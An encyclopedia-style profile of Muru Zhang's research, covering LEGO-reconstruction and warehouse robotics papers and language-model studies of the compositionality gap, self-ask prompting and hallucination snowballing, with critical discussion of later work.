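# Muru Zhang: research on language model reasoning and hallucination, from the University of Washington to USC

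## Study and first research at the University of Washington, 2020–2024

Muru Zhang is a computer scientist who studies language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text and can therefore answer questions and write. Their best-known work is two papers from their student years at the University of Washington in Seattle. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022) is about models that can correctly state two facts but fail to combine them. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) is about models that give a wrong answer and then produce more false claims in support of it. Ofir Press and Noah A. Smith co-authored both.

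In a CV, Zhang lists two bachelor's degrees from Washington, in computer science and in mathematics, both dated September 2020 to June 2022. Zhang then did a master's degree in computer science from September 2022 to June 2024, with Smith as adviser. They also spent nine quarters as a teaching assistant, eight in courses on algorithms and the foundations of computing and one in natural language processing, before leaving for a PhD at the University of Southern California.

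On a personal homepage, Zhang names Smith, Press and Aaron Walsman as mentors from these years. According to a 2022 CV, Smith was then Amazon Professor of Machine Learning at the university and Senior Director of NLP Research at the Allen Institute for AI, also in Seattle. The university has since made Smith its first Vice Provost for Artificial Intelligence. Press was a doctoral student of Smith's and finished in 2023, according to the alumni list of Smith's research group, Noah's ARK. Press's thesis was on ways to improve language models other than making them larger. Press spent two years at Facebook AI Research during the doctorate and held a postdoctoral post at Princeton after it, according to a conference biography. Walsman is the first author of three of the papers below.

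Zhang did language and robotics research at the same time. According to an earlier CV, Zhang worked in Dieter Fox's Robotics and State Estimation Lab from September 2020 to September 2022 and joined Smith's group in March 2022. A third post, on a warehouse robot project with Amazon, ran from June 2022 to March 2023, overlapping with both of the others in the summer of 2022. Papers from the two fields were also interspersed. The first LEGO paper came out in July 2022, the compositionality gap paper that October, the snowballing paper in May 2023, and the warehouse paper six months later.

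Zhang co-wrote seven papers from the Washington years, as first author of the snowballing paper and second author of the other six. In computer science the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so the robotics papers are better evidence of what Zhang learned and worked on than of an independent research program.

### Taking LEGO models apart and rebuilding them

In *Break and Make* (2022), presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), Walsman, Zhang and four colleagues posed a reverse-engineering problem. An agent, a program that chooses actions one at a time, receives a LEGO model it has never seen. In the "Break" phase, it takes the model apart by clicking on points in a rendered image. The scene is then cleared, and in the "Make" phase the agent has to rebuild the model from scratch. A single look at the intact model is not enough, because outer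 bricks hide inner ones and many bricks look alike when partly covered.

The team built a simulator for this, LTRON, with 1,727 fan-made models of 5 to 7,302 bricks. Most were far too large for the learning methods of the day, so the team cut them into pieces of two, four or eight bricks. It also generated random assemblies from only six brick types and six colors. A planning program with access to the simulator's hidden state produced example runs, and neural networks learned to copy them. The better networks were mostly transformers, the design that most language models use.

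The strictest of the four scores counts a brick as correct only if its shape, color and position all match the original, once the two models have been lined up as well as possible. If *TP* is the number of correct bricks, *FP* the number of wrong or surplus ones and *FN* the number missing, the score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

which is 1 for a perfect copy. On random two-brick models the best network reached 0.58. On eight bricks it reached 0.12, and on eight-brick pieces of fan-made models 0.04. Walsman, working by hand through a crude interface, rebuilt eight of ten two-brick models perfectly. That is enough to show that the task can be done, though it is a test of one person, who knew the task well, on its easiest version.

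Walsman and colleagues ran two checks to find out why the networks did so badly. When they supplied the right brick shapes and colors automatically, one transformer's strict score stayed at 0.57, so forgetting which bricks to use was not the main problem. A separate network could locate the bricks in a single image almost perfectly. They therefore suspected that the networks struggled because the task requires spatially precise memory over many steps and has a very large number of possible actions.

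The follow-up, *Learning to Build by Building Your Own Instructions* (2024), addressed memory directly. In it, Walsman, Zhang and three colleagues, again publishing at ECCV, described InstructioNet, an agent that makes its own instruction booklet. As it takes a model apart, it saves an image of each stage on top of a stack. When it finishes, the top image shows the last brick or so and the bottom one shows the complete model. To rebuild, the agent compares the current scene with the top image and adds bricks until the two match. It then discards that image and moves to the next, which shows slightly more of the model. The network therefore has to consider only two images at a time, however long the task.

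The strict score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 on two random bricks, from 0.25 to 0.71 on four, and from 0.12 to 0.63 on eight. On a new set of vehicles with an average of 31 bricks, InstructioNet scored 0.53. The team could not train the older networks on the vehicles because those networks need the whole history of images for every decision. The comparison is approximate because the simulator had changed somewhat between the two papers. That change probably does not explain the fivefold gain on eight bricks.

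The booklet accounts for only part of the improvement, however. The second paper also changed how the network learns where to click, and when the team replaced that method with either of two alternatives, the two-brick score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 or 0.66. InstructioNet also has trouble recovering from its mistakes. In one example, it knocked a wing out of place with a misclick and never got it back into position. The approach also assumes that building is roughly the reverse of taking apart, and training requires an expert program that can supply the correct action.

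*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (2023), by Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, dates from between the two LEGO projects and examines how an expert of this sort can be a bad teacher. Zhang was second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The problem arises when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and a note in a side room identifies the right one. An expert who already knows the answer walks straight to the right door. A learner who copies the expert also walks straight to a door, but it is the wrong one half the time. The learner should read the note first, but the expert never demonstrates that.

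Walsman and colleagues worked out conditions on the expert under which its advice alone is enough for the learner to find the best behavior available to it. For cases that fail these conditions, they proposed Elf Distillation ("Explorer Learning from Follower"), a training method that also uses the environment's rewards. It outperformed strong alternatives in two families of simulated environments, Minigrid and ViZDoom. The planner in *Break and Make* had much the same defect as the expert at the door. It used the simulator's hidden state, and its example runs were not guaranteed to contain enough information for a learner to rebuild the model. InstructioNet's expert has the agent save a picture after every brick it removes, which partly addresses this problem.

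### Warehouse shelves and handwritten music

The Amazon project was closer to practical use. People add, remove and move products on crowded warehouse shelves between photographs. A robot fetching a particular item must recognize it in the latest photograph, perhaps turned or half hidden, even if its training included no products of that kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues presented a system for this in *STOW* (2023) at the Conference on Robot Learning. Zhang is the second of five authors and, according to their CV, worked on perception, building the model that outlines and tracks the objects.

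STOW outlines the objects in each photograph and matches them across photographs at the same time. The usual approach outlines them separately first, so the other photographs cannot help correct a bad outline. STOW's network proposes around a hundred candidate objects per photograph and shares information between candidates from all the photographs through *attention*, the operation by which a transformer updates each element of its input using the others. It then links the most similar candidates and treats them as the same object.

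Li and colleagues trained STOW only on computer-generated scenes and tested it on real photographs. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 55.6 for shelves and 49.7 for tabletops, while the best competing method scored 42.7 and 27.7. On computer-generated tabletops, the same competitor scored 71.6 to STOW's 74.1, so most of STOW's advantage on real tabletops comes from better handling of the move from simulation to reality. The team also tested each method on a real robot arm, with 82 attempts at picking an item. STOW succeeded in 74.4% of its attempts, compared with 46.3% and 40.2% for two other methods.

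Zhang's last project with Smith's group from this period was about sheet music. Optical music recognition turns an image of a score into a digital file, and one common design first detects the symbols and then works out which belong together, such as a note head and its stem. Researchers had mostly trained the second step on perfect lists of symbols, which no real detector produces. In *Toward a More Complete OMR Solution*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained it on a detector's output, including the errors. The paper, with Zhang again second of five authors, appeared at the conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval.

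The change raised the score for the whole process by 1.8 percentage points on the full set of symbols. Also passing on the detector's uncertainty (for example, that a mark is probably a rest but might be a flag) added another 1.3 points. These gains are modest and come from a single collection of 140 handwritten pages. Zhang's paper on snowballing also centers on how mistakes in an earlier step carry over to a later one, but there both steps take place inside one language model.

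### How language models produce text

A language model handles text in *tokens*, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. (InstructioNet's transformer does something similar with pictures, cutting each into 64 square tiles and treating every tile as a token.) Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, written

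p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The software around the model picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps. In ordinary use, the software doesn't change a token after adding it, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

Inside a transformer, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token's numbers take in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can reflect what the word refers to. After the last layer, the model computes probabilities for the next token. What the layers compute depends on the model's *weights*, often many billions of numbers adjusted during training. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets no more layers per token than an easy one.

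The *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model to continue. It can be a bare question or include instructions and a few worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so a student with access to a company's model over the internet can test a new method without the expense of training.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The training described above rewards probable text, and a false sentence can be very probable. A model asked where a little-known chemist was born may name a plausible city in the same tone it would use for the capital of France. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. It also does not specify whether the correct fact is missing from the model's weights or is stored there but the model failed to produce it. This distinction is important to the snowballing paper.

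*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives two hours and 35 minutes later, a model that has to state the arrival time immediately must do the whole sum within its fixed stack of layers. If it first writes that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, it can use that result from the text and only has to add 35 minutes to get 12:15. The reasoning has to come first because an explanation written after the answer can't change it. The written reasoning can also be wrong. If the model writes 11:50 instead of 11:40, it will probably add 35 minutes to that.

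## The compositionality gap and self-ask prompting, 2022–2023

A language model needs two facts to work out when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died: who gave the speech and when that person died. In October 2022 Ofir Press, Zhang, Sewon Min, Ludwig Schmidt, Noah Smith and Mike Lewis released a paper on how often models have both facts and still get such a question wrong. It appeared in 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Press was first author and Zhang second, so the ideas can't be credited to Zhang alone.

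### The measure and the test questions

A *multi-hop question* is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts. Each of its sub-questions asks for one of them. The *compositionality gap* covers only the multi-hop questions whose sub-questions a model all answers correctly. It is the share of those on which the model still gets the whole question wrong:

gap = (sub-questions all right, whole question wrong) / (sub-questions all right).

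In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 100 two-hop questions. The model answers both sub-questions correctly for 50 of them, but gets the whole question wrong on 20 of those 50, so the compositionality gap is 40%. The other 50 questions don't count, because a missing fact is enough to explain a wrong answer.

The test only works if the model has to combine the facts. If a web page in the training text answers the whole question in one sentence, a model can repeat that sentence without using either fact separately. Press and colleagues therefore joined facts that were unlikely to appear together. Their main dataset, Compositional Celebrities, is about famous people. A question in this style might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain actor was born. Many pages give the actor's birth year and many list Olympic hosts, but few are likely to include both.

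This precaution was weaker than it looked. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) compared the celebrity questions with a training corpus and found that the subject and the final answer appeared together for 85.3% of them. A model could therefore sometimes guess the answer from association, even if the corpus never stated the connection, since a common answer such as "United States" will appear near almost any film star. Such guesses would make the measured gap too small, so they don't undermine the claim that a gap exists.

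The team tested GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models of different sizes, and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. According to Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, larger models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones. A constant gap would produce that pattern. If the gap stays at 40% while the number of questions for which a model gets both sub-answers right rises from 50 to 80, the number it answers correctly as a whole rises from 30 to 48. The larger model does better on multi-hop questions because it knows more, but it is no more likely to combine two facts it knows. Plaat and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability does not depend on model size. That conclusion seems too broad to rest on one family of models and one kind of factual question.

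### How self-ask works

The paper also proposed *self-ask*, a prompting method in which the model writes and answers follow-up questions before it answers the main one. The prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed format, followed by the new question. On the question about the speech, a successful run goes like this:

1. The prompt ends by asking whether follow-up questions are needed, and the model writes "Yes".
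2. After the label "Follow up", the model writes an easier question: who gave the "I have a dream" speech?
3. After the label "Intermediate answer", it writes "Martin Luther King Jr."
4. It writes a second follow-up, which now contains the name: when did Martin Luther King Jr. die? The intermediate answer is April 4, 1968.
5. It gives that date as the final answer.

By the fourth step, the model has to answer an ordinary question about one fact. Chain-of-thought prompting can produce the same two facts in the same order, but self-ask makes the model state each sub-question before answering it and marks questions and answers with fixed labels.

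The labels also let other software answer the follow-up questions with a search engine. The software stops the model after it writes a follow-up question, searches for that question, and inserts the result as the intermediate answer. The model then uses the result to write the next follow-up. This can supply facts the model lacks, which neither chain of thought nor plain self-ask can do.

Plaat and colleagues report that self-ask improved on chain of thought by only a few percentage points on three sets of multi-hop questions. Most of the benefit probably comes from writing down the intermediate answer, which both methods do. Self-ask's more distinctive contribution was a simple way to split a question into searches.

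### Later tests of the gap

Later researchers have tested the gap and self-ask on other kinds of problem. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), Alazraki, Chen and colleagues combined a common-sense step with a single arithmetic operation. One question lists the tools in a garage, including one power drill, three extension cords, one leaf blower and several hammers, and asks how many belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The model has to pick out the electrical items and add 1 + 3 + 1.

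With chain of thought, 16 models solved both steps separately on an average of 80% of questions, but solved the whole question on only 51%. Alazraki and colleagues report this as a gap of 29%. With self-ask the gap was 27%, but the effect varied widely between models. Self-ask raised one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 60.0% to 68.3% on the whole questions, and lowered another model of the same size, SimpleRL, from 66.7% to 57.2%. Crowd-workers got both steps right 79% of the time and the whole question right 83% of the time, with different people answering the steps and the whole questions.

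Alazraki and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the term "compositionality gap", but they calculate these percentages differently. They subtract the share of whole questions answered correctly from the share with both steps answered correctly, which gives a difference in percentage points rather than the 2022 paper's ratio. In the invented example above, subtraction would give 20 points if the model got none of the other 50 questions right, while the ratio gives 40%. Converted to a ratio, AgentCoMa's chain-of-thought result is at least 29/80, or about 36%. It would be higher if models got some whole questions right despite failing a step.

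The same 16 models had almost no gap on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop factual questions from the 2022 paper. They answered both sub-questions correctly for 53% of the questions and the whole question correctly for 52%. In more than four fifths of the wrong answers, the model also got at least one sub-question wrong. The other failures, where both sub-answers were right, would still count toward the original ratio, so it is probably small but not zero. On this kind of question, a model that writes out its reasoning now fails mostly because it lacks a fact.

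Alazraki and colleagues found signs that questions mixing arithmetic and common-sense steps are rare in training text, which may help explain why AgentCoMa was so much harder. In two models, they also looked at which neurons, the small computing units inside a network, contributed to the answer. The neurons involved in the whole question overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic step, but by only 3% and 10% with those for the common-sense step. This fits the idea that the models treated the questions as plain arithmetic, though two models are limited evidence. Part of the difficulty may also be noticing that there is a choice to make. Another question gives the sizes of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how much floor to mop. A sub-question asking which floor to mop would reveal that choice, but self-ask helps only if the model generates the sub-question itself.

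Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, came closer to the original ratio and tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of their 967 multiple-choice questions joins four hops, at least one of them mathematical. One question is which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that a group of seven can form. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, *n* is 35, and the answer is Fine Gael.

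When the models got all four sub-questions right but had to answer the whole question directly, they were correct only about 60% of the time, a gap of about 40%. Chain of thought added 21.9 points, which leaves a gap of roughly 18%. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose because these questions are longer and involve calculation, and because a model can guess among four options. Still, better factual knowledge has not removed the problem. Written reasoning cannot replace knowledge either, since chain of thought brought no gain when the models got three of the four sub-questions wrong.

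Chain of thought is also less dependable outside text. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take recorded speech as input. Asking the models to work step by step improved all four on factual questions, by 1.9 to 14.6 points, but made two of them worse at arithmetic.

In mathematics, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They gave six models a list of each problem's intermediate steps with the correct answer to every step. The models solved every listed step separately but still failed the whole problem, even with this help, on 33–48% of 354 problems, or 24–37% after the team removed apparent grading errors. These are shares of all the problems, not just those whose steps the model solved. They don't show how common such failures are in general, because the team selected problems on which one small model had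 already solved the steps and failed the whole. The team also withheld the last step, which produces the final answer, and did not test it separately, so some models may have failed only because that step was hard.

### Answering without written reasoning

A model that has to answer immediately must find the linking fact and use it without writing it down, which researchers call *latent* reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* tested this in 41 models, with controls against shortcuts such as familiar associations. GPT-4o succeeded on 7.6% of the questions when it answered immediately and on 92.8% with chain of thought. Success was above 80% when the unstated link was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better, which agrees with the 2022 finding from a test with looser controls.

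Newer models do considerably better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

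For the Opus 4 and Gemini scores, Greenblatt added filler after each question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. The Gemini result is somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response containing reasoning as wrong, but the service might occasionally have hidden the reasoning. The scores also include questions whose separate facts a model may not have known, so they understate how often it combined facts it did know.

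Greenblatt also checked a January 2023 prediction by Leo Gao, another AI researcher, that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. But adding two recalled numbers is easier than using one fact to look up another. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on a larger set of similar sums, but 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum.

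It is unclear how much of this progress comes from size, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, and newer models also differ in their data and training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, provide better evidence on training because they compared open models of similar size. They also used a stricter test of what a model knows. Since a model may answer a sub-question correctly in one wording but not in another, they counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly across several wordings. This excluded 15–44% of the cases that the usual check would have accepted and lowered the failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 points, so unstable knowledge explains only part of the gap.

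Three of the models had nearly the same stable knowledge of dates and events, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of two-fact questions. The developers of the best model had used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, while the worst had learned to imitate written examples of reasoning. Because each figure rests on only 17 to 25 questions and the models did not all start from the same base, Yu and colleagues also trained several copies of a single model with reinforcement learning on multi-fact questions. Failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points, while the stability of the model's knowledge changed by only 1 to 3. The skill carried over weakly to longer questions not included in the training. Chain of thought, with no further training, cut failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level.

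Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts. They could not combine two of these facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine one with a fact they already had. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models learned about 100,000 people. For people who had never appeared in multi-hop training questions, a model could correctly name someone's friend and give the friend's birthday, but still almost always fail when asked for the friend's birthday in a single question that did not name the friend.

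Zili Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. The training data included every fact separately, but only some of them in two-hop questions. Afterward the model could combine a new pair of facts only if the second had already served as the second hop in other training questions. The lower layers found the linking item correctly in either case. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that item, but training on separate facts had mostly trained them to pass along an answer the lower layers had already found.

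Zili Zhang and colleagues got around this by running the network's output through the same layers a second time, so the same weights handled both lookups. The redesigned network succeeded on every type of pair. Self-ask and chain of thought do something similar without changing the network. Once the model has written "Martin Luther King Jr.", the name is part of its input, and the search for the date of death starts from the first layer.

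## Hallucination snowballing, 2023–2024

Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, so one mistake can lead to others. In spring 2023, Zhang and four co-authors asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no and gave the factorization 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When they asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

The false factorization is a *snowballed hallucination*, a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier wrong answer and rejects when asked about it separately. The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, which Zhang wrote with Press, Smith, William Merrill and Alisa Liu. The paper came out as a preprint in 2023 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Zhang and colleagues argued that missing knowledge, a common explanation for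 hallucination, cannot account for some false claims, because the model seems to have the knowledge to reject them.

### Why an early answer can cause trouble

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when two conditions hold. One is that the model commits to an answer before explaining it. On their yes/no questions, GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time. If the model answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime, that word stays in the text, and going on to show that the number is prime would be incoherent. The most likely continuation is therefore an argument for "No".

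The other condition is that the question takes more consecutive steps than the model can carry out before its first word. The fixed number of layers sets that limit, since each layer needs the output of the one below. Merrill had shown in earlier work with Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer generating a single token can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Tracing a route through a list of flights does not seem to belong to this class, since each step starts from the city where the last one ended. If it did, so would every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory, which most theorists considered highly unlikely.

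The argument is less conclusive for the actual test questions. It concerns inputs of growing size, and Zhang and colleagues note that it applies only above some level of difficulty. Their flight lists all have the same 12-flight layout and the numbers in their primality questions are below 20,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out a correct one-step answer. For primality, they argue only that a TC⁰ test would also run in very little memory, which would be surprising. The theorem doesn't cover the third kind of question, about US senators.

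### The questions and the separate check

The team wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- **Primes.** Is a given number prime? The numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always yes.
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The team removed every pairing that had a real match, so the answer is always no.
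- **Flights.** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? The answer is again always no.

Because every question in a set has the same correct answer, each wrong answer needs a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. The team extracted that claim and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the earlier answer in the input. They counted the claim as snowballed only if the model now rejected it.

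| Model | Measure | Flights | Primes | Senators | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Wrong answers | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.13% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wrong claims recognized | 96.6% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 67.37% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong answers | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.40% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong claims recognized | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 87.03% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | Wrong answers | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.67% |
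| LLaMA2-70B-chat | Wrong claims recognized | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 93.67% |

The means weight each set equally, even though the models made different numbers of mistakes on each. Pooling all the mistakes barely changes the recognition figures (68.6%, 86.8% and 94.6%). However, the averages hide that GPT-3.5 recognized only about a third of its false factorizations, so for most of them the experiment gives no evidence that it could detect the error.

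One of GPT-4's answers about senators is an example of snowballing. GPT-4 claimed that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania and named John P. Hale. It correctly added that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but then falsely claimed that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it gave Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania, as Hale's college.

### Attempts to prevent it

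If early commitment is the problem, reasoning before answering should help. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut GPT-4's error rate from 83.40% to 3.87% and GPT-3.5's from 60.13% to 9.40%. LLaMA2 did not improve overall. Its error rate fell on questions about flights and senators but rose from 49.6% to 73.4% on questions about prime numbers.

According to the 2023 preprint, even with this prompt, snowballing occurred in 95% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong (55 of 58 errors in 1,500 questions). The original prompt had produced 1,086 snowballed hallucinations on the same questions, so this prompt reduced their number by about 95%.

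For the ICML version, the team added harder sets that put three problems into one question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's error rate was back up to 56.87%, and GPT-3.5's was 60.20%. Having more chances to make an error would explain only part of this. If GPT-4 had failed each part independently at its single-question rate, and any failure had made the whole answer wrong, it would have missed about 12% of the flight questions, 21% of the prime questions and none of the senator questions. It actually missed 40.0%, 70.4% and 60.2%. After reading the outputs, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had gone back to committing to an answer early despite the prompt.

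The prime-number result needs some caution. The paper's sample question lists 2171, which is 13 × 167, so the correct answer to that question is yes. The mistake may be only in the illustration, but if the data contain other such numbers, the team counted some correct answers as errors.

Changing how the models pick tokens did not help much either. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely, left GPT-4's error rate above 81%. *Beam search* keeps several possible continuations going and chooses among them later, so it might in principle recover from a bad start to an answer. The team could test it only on LLaMA2 because OpenAI didn't offer it. The error rate fell on questions about primes but rose on those about senators, and the average stayed at 66.67%.

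Zhang and colleagues therefore suggested training models on examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then the right solution. People correct themselves while drafting, but published text rarely includes the discarded attempts, so models are otherwise trained on few examples of a writer correcting a mistake. The team did not test this proposal, though they had seen GPT-4 correct itself in a few cases.

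### What a fixed answer can hide

The error rates are hard to interpret because all the questions in a set have the same correct answer. A model that always answered "No" would get every prime question wrong and every senator and flight question right without working anything out.

The same prime numbers became part of a public dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on 500 primes from Zhang's data. Scientific American reported their early result that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really testing the numbers.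 Chen and colleagues later added composites of their own. When they asked for a direct answer, as Zhang's main experiment had, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, where chance would give 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also applies to the error rates for snowballing, though they were writing about other work. When Zhang and colleagues reran their questions in March 2024, GPT-4's error rate rose from 74.8% to 98.8% on primes but fell from 87.0% to 52.6% on senators and from 88.4% to 76.2% on flights. A general shift toward "No" would produce all three changes. GPT-3.5's error rate rose on all three sets, which a general shift toward either "Yes" or "No" cannot explain.

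None of this contradicts the theory. A model that can't work out the answer in one step has to guess, and it may well have a habitual guess. But in that case, the 83.40% is a poor guide to how often GPT-4 would be wrong on a mixed set of questions. The testing tool garak, which looks for weaknesses in language models, nevertheless uses the data with the fixed answers unchanged. The names of its detectors, "DontStartYes" and "DontStartNo", suggest that it looks at how the answer begins. That would measure the initial mistake but omit the separate check that defines snowballing.

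The separate check has a similar weakness. Every number in the prime set is prime, so the correct reply to "Is it divisible by 13?" is always no. A habit of answering "No" would look exactly like knowledge. A fairer measure would also include true factors:

net recognition = share of false claims rejected − share of true claims rejected.

If a model rejects 92% of false factors but also 90% of true ones, its net recognition (the difference between the two rates) is only 2 points. If it instead rejects 5% of true factors, its net recognition is 87 points, which is strong evidence that it knows which factors are true.

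Zhang and colleagues report no such control. Some of their results do count against a simple bias toward answering "No". GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factors. The senator check also includes whether the person represented the state, where the correct answer can be "Yes", and GPT-4 got that part right for Hale. But the paper gives no separate scores for such questions, and GPT-4's 92.5% on factors could still reflect a bias toward "No".

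Even if GPT-4 really did recognize its claim as false, that would not prove that the early answer caused the claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that producing a valid statement is in some sense harder than judging whether one is valid. GPT-4 might therefore invent a bad factorization and later reject it because the second task is easier. A direct test would ask a model the same question with and without the earlier mistake in its input.

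### Snowballing in images, long answers and chains of agents

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested for snowballing in models that take both images and text. They asked 4,973 questions about pictures, once on their own and once after a conversation in which the model appeared to have described the picture wrongly. When the models were asked for a short answer, the accuracy of every open model fell by at least 31 percentage points. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71.24% to 14.96%, while GPT-4V fell only from 60.49% to 52.00%. The question and the picture stayed the same, so the false description must have caused most of the loss.

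ChatGPT had written those false descriptions, so the models were not strictly repeating their own mistakes. In a smaller trial that used the models' own errors, more than 59% of the answers repeated the earlier error on questions that the models could answer correctly in isolation. Zhong and colleagues also reduced snowballed errors by more than 24%, without any training, by giving the picture more weight when the model generates text.

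In long written answers, one false claim also tends to follow another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters (weights) was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, it was 1.71 times as likely.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". But the ratio rises partly because the larger model was much less likely to make an unsupported claim after a supported one (29%, against 74% for the small model). Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was still more accurate even after a mistake. Difficult topics could also produce runs of errors without any snowballing. Chakrabarti has better evidence of cause and effect from an experiment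 in which a stronger model helped adjust the choice of words after the first mistake. This cut later unsupported claims by 35–74%, though anyone with access to the stronger model could use it to write the whole answer.

Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar used the name for a rather different problem in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). They planted 346 false figures in a chain of four AI agents that write financial analysis. As the agents turned a raw figure into a calculation, then prose, then an approved conclusion, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. Checks between the agents reduced the share of surviving errors to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. The main difficulty here is that a reworded error is harder to look up. Singh and Pawar did not require the model that repeats an error to be able to reject it separately, so their result supports early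 checking more than Zhang's explanation.

### Can models take a mistake back?

Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) came closer to the original question. They collected wrong answers from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. They kept only the answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about details such as Clinton's birthplace. They then placed the answer in the model's output and let it continue. Llama 3.1 retracted 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 15% on another, while the other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13%. Yang and Jia also included correct answers, a kind of control the 2023 experiment lacked, so a model that retracted everything would not score well.

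Yang and Jia also looked at why retraction is so rare. A model's internal state might reflect that its answer is wrong without this stopping the model from continuing, or it might not reflect the error during writing. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell true answers from false ones on other questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at separating right from wrong but good at predicting which ones the model would retract. Pushing the internal signal toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, while pushing it toward "right" nearly stopped retraction.

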